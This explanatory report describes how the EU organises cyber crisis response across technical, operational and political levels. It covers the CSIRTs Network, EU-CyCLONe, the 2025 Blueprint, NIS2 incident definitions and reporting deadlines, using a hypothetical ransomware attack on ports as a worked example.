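# The EU CSIRTs Network, EU-CyCLONe and the European Blueprint for Cyber Crises

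## How Europe came to organise cyber crisis response on three levels

A cyberattack or even a faulty software update can stop hospitals, airports and payment systems in several countries on the same day. The European Union's 27 national governments are primarily responsible for responding, each with its own response teams, crisis managers and ministers. The EU connects them at three levels. Technical teams exchange data in the CSIRTs Network. Officials who manage cyber crises for their governments cooperate in EU-CyCLONe, the European cyber crisis liaison organisation network. Ministers coordinate through the Council of the European Union. The *Council Recommendation on an EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025), known as the Blueprint, is the current guide to how these levels work together.

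The EU assembled this arrangement piece by piece between 2016 and 2025, and the middle part came late.

### The teams and the agencies

A CSIRT is a computer security incident response team. If ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's files until someone pays, gets into a hospital, the hospital reports it to the national CSIRT, directly or through a regulator. The CSIRT's analysts help contain the damage where they can, collect forensic data from the infected machines and try to work out how the intruders got in. They also extract indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as an IP address or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file, that point with high confidence to an intrusion. This work helps others because a second hospital, or a CSIRT in another country, can search its own systems for the same traces. Between incidents, the analysts monitor threats, send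 out warnings and, if an organisation asks, scan its systems for weaknesses.

Every EU country must have at least one CSIRT. This duty now comes from NIS2 (Directive (EU) 2022/2555), the EU law that sets cybersecurity duties for critical sectors such as energy, transport, banking and health. NIS2 also requires CSIRTs to have secure premises, backup systems, a spare workspace, enough staff to be available at all times, and several ways to contact others and be contacted. These requirements are apparently meant to keep a CSIRT working if it loses its own phones and servers during an attack.

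ENISA, the EU Agency for Cybersecurity, was established in 2004. Its staff advise governments, run exercises (including the pan-European Cyber Europe series, which began in 2010) and provide the secretariat of both the CSIRTs Network and EU-CyCLONe, but the agency has no command over the national teams. CERT-EU is closer to an ordinary CSIRT, but it serves the EU's own institutions and agencies. It belongs to the CSIRTs Network alongside the national teams.

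### What binds governments and what does not

The EU's cyber crisis system combines several types of legal act. Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union defines the force of each (European Union, 2012). A regulation binds in its entirety and applies directly in every member state. A directive binds each state to a result but lets it choose the form and methods, so national authorities must write it into national law, a step called transposition. A recommendation has no binding force.

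NIS2 is a directive, so a hospital or a power company has to obey its own country's version of the rules. The directive entered into force in January 2023, and governments had until 17 October 2024 to adopt national measures to implement it.

The Blueprint is a recommendation, so it is not legally binding. In its *Proposal for a Council Recommendation for an EU Blueprint* (2025), the European Commission (the EU's executive) defended that choice by arguing that a Council recommendation signals the member states' commitment and complements the binding rules, above all NIS2. This is a fair point, since NIS2 already obliges each country to have a CSIRT, a crisis authority and a crisis plan. But much of what remains voluntary is the coordination between them, which may matter most in a fast-moving incident.

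The Cyber Solidarity Act of 2025 is a regulation, the strongest of the three forms, but the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Cyber Solidarity Act* page describes it as "purely voluntary legislation". It creates tools and funding that governments may choose to use.

### Who answers for an incident

The whole design follows the principle of subsidiarity, so member states are responsible for incidents that affect them, and the EU supports and connects them. The European Commission's first Blueprint, *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2017/1584* (2017), gave member states "the primary responsibility for the response", and the Council of the European Union kept that wording almost unchanged eight years later. Member states are also responsible for informing the public, although they are supposed to align their messages where they can.

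The EU's limited role has a legal as well as a political reason. The EU treaties contain no explicit legal basis for regulating cybersecurity, as the journal article *The Cyber Solidarity Act* points out, so EU legislators have relied on Article 114, which lets them make rules for the internal market. They therefore justify EU action on the grounds that an incident in one country can disrupt business in the rest, rather than by any general EU responsibility for security. Day to day, national teams share information across borders largely by choice, and both Blueprints describe this routine exchange as voluntary.

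### Three levels and the question each one answers

Return to the ransomware, and suppose it has now reached hospitals in four countries.

At the technical level, CSIRT analysts try to find out what is broken and how to fix it. They compare malware samples, look for the weakness the malware exploits and publish advice on closing it.

At the operational level, national crisis managers want to know who is affected and what they need. For example, they ask how many hospitals have stopped admitting patients, whether the disruption is spreading to pharmacies or ambulance dispatch, and which countries are running out of specialists. They assess the consequences across the EU, propose ways to limit them and prepare the decisions ministers may have to take.

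At the political level, ministers decide what governments should do. They might send emergency support to the worst-hit country, agree on a common public message, or respond to a foreign state that they hold responsible, possibly with sanctions. Much of the problem by then has little to do with computers, so the European Commission defined the political level as the management of "both cyber and non-cyber aspects of the crisis".

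Under the 2017 Blueprint, the lower levels are supposed to "alert, inform and support the higher levels", which reply with guidance and decisions. Passing an incident upward is called escalation, but the lower levels keep working on it, so analysts continue their analysis while ministers meet. Most incidents are never escalated. In the Commission's judgement, the great majority fall well short of a national crisis, let alone a European one.

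The same three levels exist inside each country. Cyprus's Digital Security Authority (DSA) describes EU-CyCLONe as a link between the technical level, where the national team CSIRT-CY works, and the ministerial committees that the government can activate if an incident is serious enough.

The operational level is the least intuitive of the three. It exists because the technical and political levels need different things from the same facts. A CSIRT in another country wants a list of IP addresses and file fingerprints, but a minister can't use that list until someone at the operational level explains what the incident means for patients, money and borders.

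### From the first network to the second Blueprint

| Date | Step | Legal form | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | NIS Directive | Directive | The CSIRTs Network |
| September 2017 | 2017 Blueprint | Commission recommendation | A description of the three levels |
| September 2020 | Launch of EU-CyCLONe | No legal act, only agreed procedures | A standing network at the operational level |
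| January 2023 | NIS2 enters into force | Directive | A legal basis for EU-CyCLONe and a crisis authority in every country |
| February 2025 | Cyber Solidarity Act enters into force | Regulation | An alert system, emergency support and incident reviews |
| June 2025 | Blueprint | Council recommendation | A new guide to the whole system, replacing that of 2017 |

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/1148* (2016), the NIS Directive, stated that member states had "very different levels of preparedness" and that an effective mechanism for cooperation was impossible while companies in different countries faced no common requirements. The directive therefore set minimum duties, and its Article 12 joined the national CSIRTs and CERT-EU in a network, with ENISA as secretariat. Sharing details of individual incidents was voluntary. The directive contained no plan for a crisis,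 as the Commission acknowledged a year later.

The Commission's Blueprint came out in September 2017, after the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, according to the cybersecurity site Cyberwatching.eu. The Commission used the existing crisis system rather than creating a new one, relying chiefly on the Integrated Political Crisis Response arrangements (IPCR), through which the Council coordinates the political response to major crises of any kind. The Blueprint went through the procedure in ten steps and noted where the cyber bodies would come in.

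The exercise showed that the EU had no regular, coordinated reports on cyber incidents and threats, which left a gap at the first step, monitoring. The Commission's remedy was a regular technical report from ENISA and, in a major incident, a situation report that the chair of the CSIRTs Network would compile from national ones. A footnote also described a voluntary "permission to act", by which one country could authorise another in advance to act at once, without going through the normal official channels. In the footnote's example, a CSIRT that wants to forward valuable information to a foreign counterpart should not have to consult its superiors first.

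The 2017 Blueprint gave no permanent body responsibility for the operational level, the middle of its three levels. The Commission named the CSIRTs Network as the central mechanism for the technical level, but for the operational level it only listed "potential actors": national authorities and CSIRTs, ENISA, CERT-EU, Europol, several Commission departments, the EU's diplomatic service and the country holding the Council's rotating presidency. None of these was a group of the national officials who manage cyber crises, with its own chair and procedures.

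As a result, the CSIRTs' situation report went more or less straight from the engineers to the political offices of the Council presidency, the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief. The Commission and the diplomatic service could combine technical findings with an assessment of their effects in the ISAA report (Integrated Situational Awareness and Analysis). But they produce it only once the IPCR is active, and deciding whether to activate the IPCR already requires a view of the effects. The presidency could first convene an informal round table with experts from the capitals, which might have been enough in a slow crisis.

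National authorities found the same gap in 2019 at Blue OLEx, a tabletop exercise in which their senior executives talked through a simulated crisis. According to ENISA's *Blue OLEx 2020* (2020), the exercise "underlined the need" for an intermediate level between the technical and the political. This is a press release from a participant, not independent evidence, but it is consistent with the gap in the 2017 text. A working group led by France and Italy designed the new network, and the member states launched it at the next Blue OLEx, held online on 29 September 2020, the date on the French cybersecurity agency's copy of the press release (ANSSI, *Blue OLEx 2020*, 2020). Juhan Lepassaar, ENISA's executive director, said the network supplied a "missing link".

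EU-CyCLONe had no basis in law for more than two years. ENISA's *EU CyCLONe* page dates its formal status to 16 January 2023, when NIS2 entered into force. NIS2 also requires every member state to designate an authority for managing large-scale cyber incidents and crises, give it adequate resources and adopt a national response plan. This requirement was probably as important as the formal status, because a network of crisis managers is of little use if some countries have nobody to send.

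Two further measures followed in 2025. One was the Cyber Solidarity Act, in force from 4 February. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), it has three pillars: a platform of security operations centres to detect threats, an emergency mechanism that includes a reserve of trusted private responders, and a procedure for reviewing major incidents afterwards.

By then the 2017 Blueprint needed updating. The European Commission listed several laws passed since 2017 that bear on cyber crises, including rules on ENISA's mandate, the EU institutions' own security, digital products and the electricity grid. The governments and agencies it consulted in 2024 wanted something clear and simple, and they agreed that it should avoid new structures. The Commission proposed the new Blueprint on 24 February 2025 and the Council adopted it on 6 June, which ENISA's *New Cyber Blueprint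 to Scale Up the EU Cybersecurity Crisis Management* (2025) describes as "record speed". The new Blueprint keeps the three levels and the principle of national responsibility. It covers preparation as well as response, whereas the 2017 text dealt almost entirely with response.

The EU now has a body at every level and a document that connects them. The people who see an incident first are mostly engineers with no say over budgets, borders or sanctions, and the ministers who do have a say are among the last to hear. The remaining question is whether information reaches people with authority fast enough for them to act on it, and whether it would if the emergency began with an AI system.

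## When an incident counts as significant, large-scale or a crisis

How far an incident is escalated through the three levels depends partly on how officials classify it. In the Blueprint, the Council of the European Union defines four terms, based as far as possible on the NIS2 directive. But the Blueprint has a wider scope than the directive, and its terms apply to incidents in any sector and at any kind of organisation.

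| Term | Test |
|---|---|
| Incident | An event compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or of services that run on networks and computers |
| Significant incident | The incident has caused or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others |
| Large-scale cybersecurity incident | The disruption is more than one EU country can handle, or at least two EU countries suffer a significant impact |
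| Cyber crisis | A large-scale incident stops the internal market from working properly, or poses serious public security and safety risks in several countries |

### What the wording lets in

The bar for an incident is low. A town library that loses its online catalogue for an hour has had one.

An incident can be significant before it causes any harm, because the definition includes incidents "capable of causing" severe disruption. A power company that finds an intruder on the computers controlling its substations has a significant incident even if the lights stay on. This matters because NIS2's reporting deadlines apply to significant incidents, and a warning is most useful before the damage occurs. But the company has to guess, in the confusion of the first hours, how severe the disruption could become. Almost any intrusion into an important system could lead to something severe, so a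 nervous company will report far more incidents than a relaxed one.

The definition of a large-scale incident covers an incident that "causes" too much disruption or "has" a significant impact, so on a strict reading officials would have to wait for the harm to occur. The Council avoids this problem in the procedural parts of the Blueprint by referring to "potential or ongoing" large-scale incidents, which lets the networks start work before the harm occurs.

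The first of the two tests for a large-scale incident is whether it exceeds a country's capacity to respond, so the same incident can meet the test in one country and not in another. Ransomware in a dozen hospitals might be disruptive but manageable for France and far beyond Malta's capacity. Capacity also changes over time, since a CSIRT that is already busy with one attack has less capacity for the next. The Blueprint contains no measure of capacity. In practice, the test probably depends on a government admitting that it can't cope, which governments may be slow to do.

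Modest incidents can meet the second test, a "significant impact" on at least two countries. If the booking system of a ferry line between Estonia and Finland failed on a summer weekend, it would affect both countries, and "significant impact" has no definition that would clearly exclude such a failure. But a much bigger incident can fail the test. In August 2025 attackers broke into Miljödata, a company that runs systems for Swedish local government. The attack affected around 200 municipalities and regions, and the data of 1.5 million Swedes later leaked (Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, *2025 Cyber Activity Balance*, 2026). Within the EU, nearly all of the damage was in Sweden, so the incident was large-scale only if it was more than Sweden could handle.

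The definition of a cyber crisis is partly circular, since it describes a large-scale incident that has escalated into a "fully-fledged" crisis. The two effects that follow are the actual criteria, and both require considerable judgement. For example, the Council gives no figure for how badly the internal market must be disrupted before it no longer works "properly", and perhaps no figure would be sensible.

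### Ransomware at the ports

In a hypothetical case, a Belgian software firm makes the program that container terminals use to assign each container to a ship or lorry. Three ports depend on it, one each in Belgium, Poland and Portugal.

At hour 2, the firm's night shift finds its servers encrypted and a ransom note. The ports are still loading ships, because each terminal keeps a few hours of plans on its own computers. This is an incident because the firm has lost access to its data, and it is significant because losing those servers could stop the cargo. The attack has not yet disrupted any country, so it is at most a potential large-scale incident.

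By hour 20 the stored plans have run out in Belgium and Poland. The cranes work, but nobody knows which container is which, and lorries are backing up onto the motorway. The Portuguese port has a better backup and keeps operating. Belgium and Poland both have enough specialists, so the incident doesn't meet the capacity test. It probably meets the two-country test, which would make it large-scale. The Blueprint wouldn't settle whether one day of queues is a significant impact, and a Polish official could fairly call it a nuisance.

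On day 3 all three ports are at a standstill. Food is spoiling in refrigerated containers, car factories inland are short of parts, and Portugal has asked for outside help because its own responders are all busy. The incident now meets both large-scale tests. It probably isn't a cyber crisis yet, because shipping lines can divert to other ports and goods still cross borders, though late and at a higher price. Even with no change on the firm's servers, the incident would meet the public safety test if hospitals in several countries ran short of medicines stuck in the containers.

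### Cases that fit badly

The definitions concern an incident's effects, so they also cover incidents without an attacker. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity Incident Taxonomy* (2018) lists malicious actions as only one of five root causes, alongside system failures, natural phenomena, human errors and third-party failures. A faulty software update, like the one that caused the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, can therefore qualify at any level, up to a crisis.

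Silent espionage fits these definitions much less well. Suppose spies read a foreign ministry's email for three years. This is an incident because it compromises confidentiality, and the harm to the people whose messages they read may make it significant. But the capacity test depends on disruption, and nothing has stopped working. The two-country test could apply if the spies read the email of ministries in two countries, but officials would have to count lost secrets as an "impact". Governments are more likely to leave such a case to diplomats and intelligence services.

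A publicly known flaw that nobody has yet exploited is not an incident. The phrase "capable of causing" doesn't change this, because it describes an incident that has already happened. The CSIRTs can still work on the flaw, since the Council wants them to exchange information about vulnerabilities and near misses as well as incidents. The harder problem is knowing whether a flaw has been exploited. Rottinger and colleagues recount that in 2025 groups linked to the Chinese state were already using two flaws before their disclosure, so incidents were under way before defenders knew about the flaws.

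### Who decides

No single EU office decides whether an incident is large-scale. A CSIRT, a national crisis authority or a sector's regulator may hear of it first, and the Council of the European Union encourages them to share what they know. The CSIRTs Network should then advise EU-CyCLONe on whether the incident may be a potential or ongoing large-scale one, but each network decides "solely and independently" whether to activate. Activating means moving from routine exchange to closer cooperation on a particular incident.

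The two networks can therefore activate at different times. At hour 2 of the ports case, the CSIRTs Network might activate to compare ransomware samples while EU-CyCLONe waits. After a faulty update, EU-CyCLONe might activate while the CSIRTs Network does not, because engineers could find the cause within an hour while crisis managers face a week of cancelled flights. Neither network has to wait for the other's permission, but they may reach different views of the same incident. The Blueprint gives no one the job of settling such disagreements and only encourages the networks to keep cooperating under agreed procedures.

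An incident's classification has some practical effects. For example, the Commission is normally an observer in EU-CyCLONe, but it becomes a member when a potential or ongoing large-scale incident has, or is likely to have, a significant impact on services that NIS2 covers.

### The common severity scale

Several of these disputes arise because there is no agreed way to rate an incident's severity. The Council therefore asked EU-CyCLONe to agree on common severity levels by 6 June 2027, 24 months after the Blueprint's adoption. ENISA is to help, and EU-CyCLONe must first consult the CSIRTs Network and the NIS Cooperation Group, where governments, the Commission and ENISA coordinate their work on NIS2.

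The scale should let officials compare incidents in different countries. It is supposed to cover the effect on services, the number and importance of the organisations affected, knock-on effects on other services and infrastructure, and the financial, reputational and political damage. Officials can count affected organisations and, with some effort, estimate financial losses, but political damage is harder to measure. The Council gives no weights to these factors, so a leak that embarrasses a minister could conceivably score higher than a two-day failure at a water company. The Blueprint also doesn't tie any action to a given level, so even the highest score would not activate either network.

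EU-CyCLONe can build on earlier work. The Commission's 2018 taxonomy graded threats as high, medium or low. The electricity industry has its own method, described in *Supporting document CACS methodology* by ENTSO-E and DSO Entity, which represent Europe's transmission and distribution grid operators. They judge whether a cyberattack is reportable by its potential impact, root cause, severity and gravity. A single scale for all sectors will have to fit alongside such methods or replace them.

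As of early December 2026, with six months left, there is no public sign of an agreed severity scale. ENISA promised its support on the day the Council adopted the Blueprint. ENISA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026) describes a new task force for putting the Blueprint into practice and EU-CyCLONe's first work programme, for 2026–2027, but lists no severity scale among the network's results. EU-CyCLONe may have an unpublished draft.

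On 26 May 2026, the NIS Cooperation Group agreed on common templates for incident reports, according to the European Commission's *NIS2 Cooperation Group adopts common templates for incident reporting* (2026). If companies everywhere describe incidents in the same format, officials can compare them more easily, but the templates do not rank them. The Council also wants the scale to improve information sharing, and pressure for that improvement has grown. In September 2026, the EU's Court of Auditors criticised the EU's response to major cyber incidents, and Muncaster (2026) reported in *EU Auditors Warn Information-Sharing Gaps Are Hindering Cyber Incident* that the criticism covered gaps in sharing.

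### Many small incidents

Officials apply all four definitions to one incident at a time, and a better scale would not change that. Rottinger and colleagues argue that much of the harm to Europe now comes from operations that are individually too small to qualify. Their figures come from the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project led by the University of Heidelberg.

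| EuRepoC's figures for EU countries | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 211 | 179 |
| Targets affected | 357 | 388 |
| Average intensity score | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Operations with an intensity of 5 or 6, the highest scores | 18 | 11 |
| Incidents in critical infrastructure | 115 | 87 |

Operations became fewer and milder, but they hit about 2.2 targets each on average, up from 1.7. Rottinger and colleagues link this increase to attacks on digital suppliers, where one break-in can reach many customers. They also found disruptive elements in over 69% of operations attributed to actors of Russian origin, up from 55% a year earlier.

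Three cases illustrate the objection. In April 2025 hackers opened the floodgates of a Norwegian dam for several hours. In late December junk traffic made the websites and online banking of La Poste, the French postal service, intermittently unavailable. On 29 December Poland fought off a coordinated attack on its energy infrastructure. Rottinger and colleagues see no evidence that any of these was large-scale under NIS2, because none hit several member states at once or overwhelmed the country concerned. (Norway isn't a member state.) But they regard all three as part of a sustained campaign that wears down administrations and the internal market. Under Article 222 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the solidarity clause, the EU and its members act jointly to help a country after a terrorist attack or a disaster. Rottinger and colleagues suggest reading the clause more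 flexibly, so that the combined effect of many operations could justify joint action.

EuRepoC's researchers work from public information, drawing on over 220 sources and 600 Twitter accounts every day, according to EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents*. In its description of the method, EuRepoC explains that specialists in IT forensics, political science and international law code each case against 60 criteria, other reviewers check the coding, and the team revises scores as new facts appear. Under EuRepoC's codebook (2023), a foiled attack counts only if the attackers had got into the network.

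The EuRepoC study is careful, but its sample is small and selective. EuRepoC concentrates on politically relevant operations and can count only those made public, so a change from 211 to 179 could partly reflect what journalists and victims chose to disclose. By comparison, ENISA analysed nearly 4,900 incidents between July 2024 and June 2025, according to CADE's *ENISA report warns of rising cyber threats across europe*, and 77% of them were attacks that flood a site with traffic. The EuRepoC study also appeared as *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (2026) in a working-paper series that its publisher, the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, does not review.

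The inference has a bigger problem. More targets per operation means that single operations are spreading more widely, and the two-country test can already catch those that cross a border. The claim about accumulation concerns many separate small operations, and the number of operations fell. The claim may still be true, but showing it would require measuring the strain itself, for example the hours CSIRTs spend on such attacks or the days of service the public loses.

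A cumulative threshold would also need that measure, along with a severity scale that lets officials add a French incident to a Polish one. It would need a time window and a normal level for comparison, because incidents always accumulate and the EU would otherwise be in permanent crisis. Officials would also have to decide which incidents belong together. Grouping them by attacker would require governments to agree on who the attacker is, and in 2025 EuRepoC recorded no joint attribution of a specific incident against an EU country. Grouping them by sector or by the flaw exploited would avoid this difficulty but could combine events that have little to do with each other.

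It is also unclear what crossing such a threshold should trigger. Crisis procedures bring people together for days or weeks, but a campaign that lasts for years probably calls for more staff, police work and diplomatic pressure. The Blueprint already asks EU-CyCLONe and the CSIRTs Network to produce a joint overview of technical and operational activity from national information. If governments supplied enough detail, that overview could reveal a build-up without a new threshold.

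## What companies must report, to whom and by when

Article 23 of the NIS2 directive requires companies to report significant incidents to the authorities and sets out the procedure. It applies to "essential" and "important" entities, the two classes of organisation that NIS2 covers. Inspectors can check essential entities at any time, but they generally act against important ones only after signs that they have broken the rules.

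Depending on the country, a company reports to the national CSIRT or to a competent authority, the regulator that supervises it under NIS2. If the report goes to the authority, the authority must forward it to the CSIRT on receipt.

### From early warning to final report

The company must first send an early warning, without undue delay and at most 24 hours after becoming aware of the significant incident. The warning can be very short. Where applicable, it indicates whether the company suspects an unlawful or malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries.

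A fuller incident notification is due within 72 hours of the same starting point. The company uses it to update the early warning, give a first assessment of severity and impact, and add any indicators of compromise it has. Trust service providers, which issue electronic signatures and similar certificates, have only 24 hours for this step when the incident affects those services. The CSIRT or the authority can also request intermediate status reports.

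The final report is due one month after the company submits the incident notification. It contains a detailed description of the incident, the likely threat or root cause, the measures taken and any cross-border impact. If the incident is still ongoing at that point, the company sends a progress report instead and submits the final report within one month of handling the incident. The month runs from submission, so a company that files its notification on the first day must finish its final report sooner than one that uses all 72 hours.

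The CSIRT or the authority must reply to the company, where possible within 24 hours of receiving the early warning. The reply includes initial feedback and, if the company asks, advice on limiting the damage. The CSIRT must also provide further technical support on request. If a crime seems likely, the company also gets guidance on reporting the incident to the police.

Each country must set its maximum fine for breaking the reporting rules at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for essential entities, and €7 million or 1.4% for important entities, whichever is higher in each case. Notifying an incident does not in itself increase a company's liability, but a cautious lawyer may still worry that the details will reveal poor security.

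Any organisation, whether or not NIS2 covers it, can also voluntarily report significant incidents, threats and near misses. Authorities may deal with compulsory reports first.

### When the clock starts

Both early deadlines depend on when a company becomes "aware" of a significant incident, a term NIS2 does not define. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) explains it for cloud providers, data centres and certain other digital firms. A company that detects something suspicious, or hears of it from a customer or a journalist, must assess it "in a timely manner". The company becomes aware once this initial assessment gives it "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a significant incident has occurred.

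The 24-hour countdown starts only after a company's initial assessment, which is sensible because otherwise every odd log entry would start it. However, the assessment has no time limit, so a company that would rather not report can keep assessing. An authority could challenge the delay afterwards, but that would do little to help neighbouring countries during the attack.

The same regulation replaces some of the guesswork about significance with numbers.

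| Service | Complete outage | Limited availability |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing, content delivery networks, managed IT and security services | More than 30 minutes | More than one hour, for over 5% of EU users or over 1 million, whichever is smaller |
| Data centres | Any length | More than one hour |
| Online marketplaces, search engines, social networks | Any length, for over 5% of EU users or over 1 million, whichever is smaller | Any length, for the same number of users |
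| Domain name resolution services, which translate web addresses into numerical ones | More than 30 minutes | Average response time above 10 seconds for more than one hour |

For all these firms, an incident is also significant if it could cause a direct loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower, or if it could lead to a death, serious harm to someone's health or the theft of trade secrets. A break-in is significant if it could cause severe disruption, even if the intruder has only gained access for later use. For a cloud provider, a suspected malicious compromise of customers' data is significant regardless of how many users it affects. Scheduled maintenance does not count as a significant incident.

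The thresholds are low for small firms. A cloud provider with 200 EU users has a significant incident if its service is limited for 11 of them for more than an hour. A provider with 40 million EU users reaches the threshold only when about a million of them are affected for that long.

The regulation counts smaller incidents at one company together if they happen at least twice in six months, have the same apparent root cause and jointly exceed the financial limit. This is a modest version of the cumulative threshold that Rottinger and colleagues want for Europe as a whole, and it is workable because a single company can add up its own losses. Organisations outside the digital services covered by the regulation, such as hospitals and water companies, have to rely on NIS2's general wording and any national guidance.

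### What the authorities must pass on

Authorities have much looser deadlines than companies. They must inform other affected countries and ENISA "without undue delay", with no limit in hours. This duty falls on the CSIRT, the competent authority or the single point of contact (a country's liaison office for NIS2), and applies where appropriate, particularly when an incident concerns two or more countries. Officials judge which countries are affected. They must also protect the company's security and commercial interests, so they may withhold details that a foreign CSIRT would want.

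The CSIRT or the competent authority may, but need not, ask the single point of contact to forward the company's notification to its counterparts abroad. After consulting the company, it may also inform the public or require the company to do so. Article 23 does not require anyone to alert EU-CyCLONe or a minister, so any further escalation depends on other rules and on officials' judgement.

Every three months, each single point of contact also sends ENISA a summary of anonymised, aggregated data on incidents, threats and near misses. Every six months, ENISA informs the NIS Cooperation Group and the CSIRTs Network of its findings. Other CSIRTs might therefore learn of a January attack through this route only in the summer, as part of a total. These summaries can show a trend, such as a rise in attacks on hospitals, but they arrive too late to help stop an attack in progress. ENISA warns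 on its one-page chart of the process that national details may vary.

### The ports on the clock

Suppose the Belgian software firm in the ports case runs its program on its own servers and is large enough for NIS2 to cover it as a cloud provider. It would answer to Belgium, where it makes its security decisions. The terminals in Belgium, Poland and Portugal, as transport companies, would each answer to the country they are in.

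At hour 3, an hour after the night shift found the encrypted servers and the ransom note, the service has been down for more than 30 minutes. The firm is therefore now aware of a significant incident, and the reporting deadlines start to run. It can already answer both questions in the early warning, since a ransom note is good evidence of malice and two of the customers are abroad. It doesn't know how the attackers got in, whether they copied any data or whether its backups work.

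**At hour 20**, the terminals in Belgium and Poland run out of stored plans and stop. If the Polish terminal's managers only now realise how serious the problem is, their early warning is due at hour 44. They could have known sooner, because NIS2 obliges the Belgian firm, where appropriate, to notify customers whom the incident is likely to affect. The Portuguese terminal is still working from its backup, and its managers may reasonably think that the backup will last and that they have nothing to report.

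**At hour 27**, the firm's early warning is due. If the firm has waited until now, two ports will have been at a standstill for seven hours before the Belgian CSIRT hears from it. The firm would have met the 24-hour limit, but it could hardly claim to have reported "without undue delay", given what it knew at hour 3. The CSIRT now knows that the attack is probably criminal and that it crosses borders, so it should inform Poland, Portugal and ENISA. It doesn't yet know how many terminals depend on the program or how long repairs will take, and would have to phone the firm to find out now.

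The CSIRT's reply is due, where possible, by **hour 51**, on the third day. The Portuguese port may also have stopped by then. If the firm had sent its warning at hour 4, the reply would have been due at hour 28, when Portugal still had time to prepare.

The fuller notification is due at hour 75. All three ports have stopped, so the impact is easy to describe. The firm has probably identified the type of ransomware and can supply some file fingerprints for other CSIRTs to search for. It may still not know how the attackers got in, which is what other firms with the same weakness most need to learn. The final report, a month later, should contain the root cause.

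The 24-hour limit is therefore a poor guide to when a warning is useful. In this case, the warning's usefulness depends almost entirely on whether the firm sends two short answers at hour 4 or hour 27, and on how quickly Belgian officials pass them on.

### One attack, several laws

NIS2 is one of several EU reporting laws. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to finance. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital components, and its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to *Europese cybermeldplicht treedt vrijdag in werking* (Visser, 2026). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers breaches of personal data.

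| Law | Who reports and what | To whom | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Essential and important entities: significant incidents | CSIRT or competent authority | 24 hours; 72 hours; final report one month after the 72-hour notification |
| DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms: major incidents in their computer systems | Financial supervisor | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major and at most 24 hours after becoming aware of it; update within 72 hours of the first notice; final report within one month of the update |
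| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers: actively exploited flaws in their products, and severe incidents affecting the products' security | CSIRT and ENISA, through one platform | 24 hours; 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix is available (flaws) or one month after the 72-hour notification (incidents) |
| GDPR | Organisations that control personal data: breaches, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Data protection authority | 72 hours; affected people without undue delay if the risk is high |

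The triggers for reporting differ, as do the deadlines. For example, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets separate criteria and thresholds for a "major" incident under DORA.

The Belgian firm could have to file three reports about one attack. It reports the outage under NIS2. If the attackers also copied its staff records, it probably has to notify the data protection authority. If they got in through a flaw in software that the firm sells to the terminals, it must also report under the Cyber Resilience Act.

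The law firm Bird & Bird complains in *Digital Omnibus package* that such rules require "similar but not identical" information on different timelines and templates. The complaint is fair, particularly for the first three days, when the people who understand the attack are also trying to repair the damage. But some of the duplication is only apparent, since banks report under DORA instead of NIS2. The recipients also need different information. A data protection authority needs to know whose records leaked, while a CSIRT needs file fingerprints, so a single form would still have to contain both.

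### The single entry point

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a remedy in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. Companies would file their reports through a single entry point, an online portal run by ENISA. *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting*, an explainer by the law firm Taylor Wessing, summarises this as "report once, share many". The laws it lists as affected include NIS2, the GDPR, DORA, the Cyber Resilience Act and the EU's rules on critical entities and electronic identification.

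Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that the proposal would leave the triggers, contents and deadlines in Article 23 unchanged. ENISA would check the format of a notification and forward it to the right national authority. The firm in the ports case would have less typing to do, but its warning would still be due by hour 27. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE objects in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) that "simplification cannot stop at the portal". It also wants a single template and aligned deadlines.

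Several governments objected instead that the ENISA portal was too complex and might put national security at risk. *EU Commission sets out details for single-entry cyber incident reporting platform* (Tar and Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February that the Commission and ENISA were offering member states a formal role in the portal's design and oversight, and that companies would keep their direct ties with national regulators. In March France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden circulated a joint paper on the subject, the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). By June several member states were rejecting the portal on both grounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. Cyprus, which then held the Council presidency, proposed a compromise in which ENISA would set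 up only an information point and countries could create their own entry points.

The security concern has some merit, because a portal holding fresh reports of break-ins from across Europe would be an attractive target. If it failed during a large attack, authorities would stop receiving reports just when they needed them. However, the EU has already accepted a similar risk, since the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report exploited flaws through a platform run by ENISA.

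CENTR, the association of Europe's national domain registries, argues that an EU portal would mainly help a limited number of companies, normally from outside the EU, because under NIS2, DORA and the GDPR a company typically answers to the one member state where it is established. This is broadly right about NIS2, with exceptions. Telecoms providers answer to every country where they offer services, and a group with subsidiaries in ten countries may have ten companies with reporting duties. CENTR's argument is also about reports to several countries, while Bird & Bird's complaint is mostly about reports under several laws, a problem the Belgian firm has even though it deals only with Belgian authorities.

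A national portal could solve that second problem, and governments have now chosen roughly this approach. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that they had agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The position replaces the ENISA portal with an entry point in each member state and an information point at EU level, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). It also covers notifying incidents across borders. The compromise that Pisonero Hernández described in June required the national systems to be interoperable. If they are not, the Council's version will do little for a company with subsidiaries in several countries.

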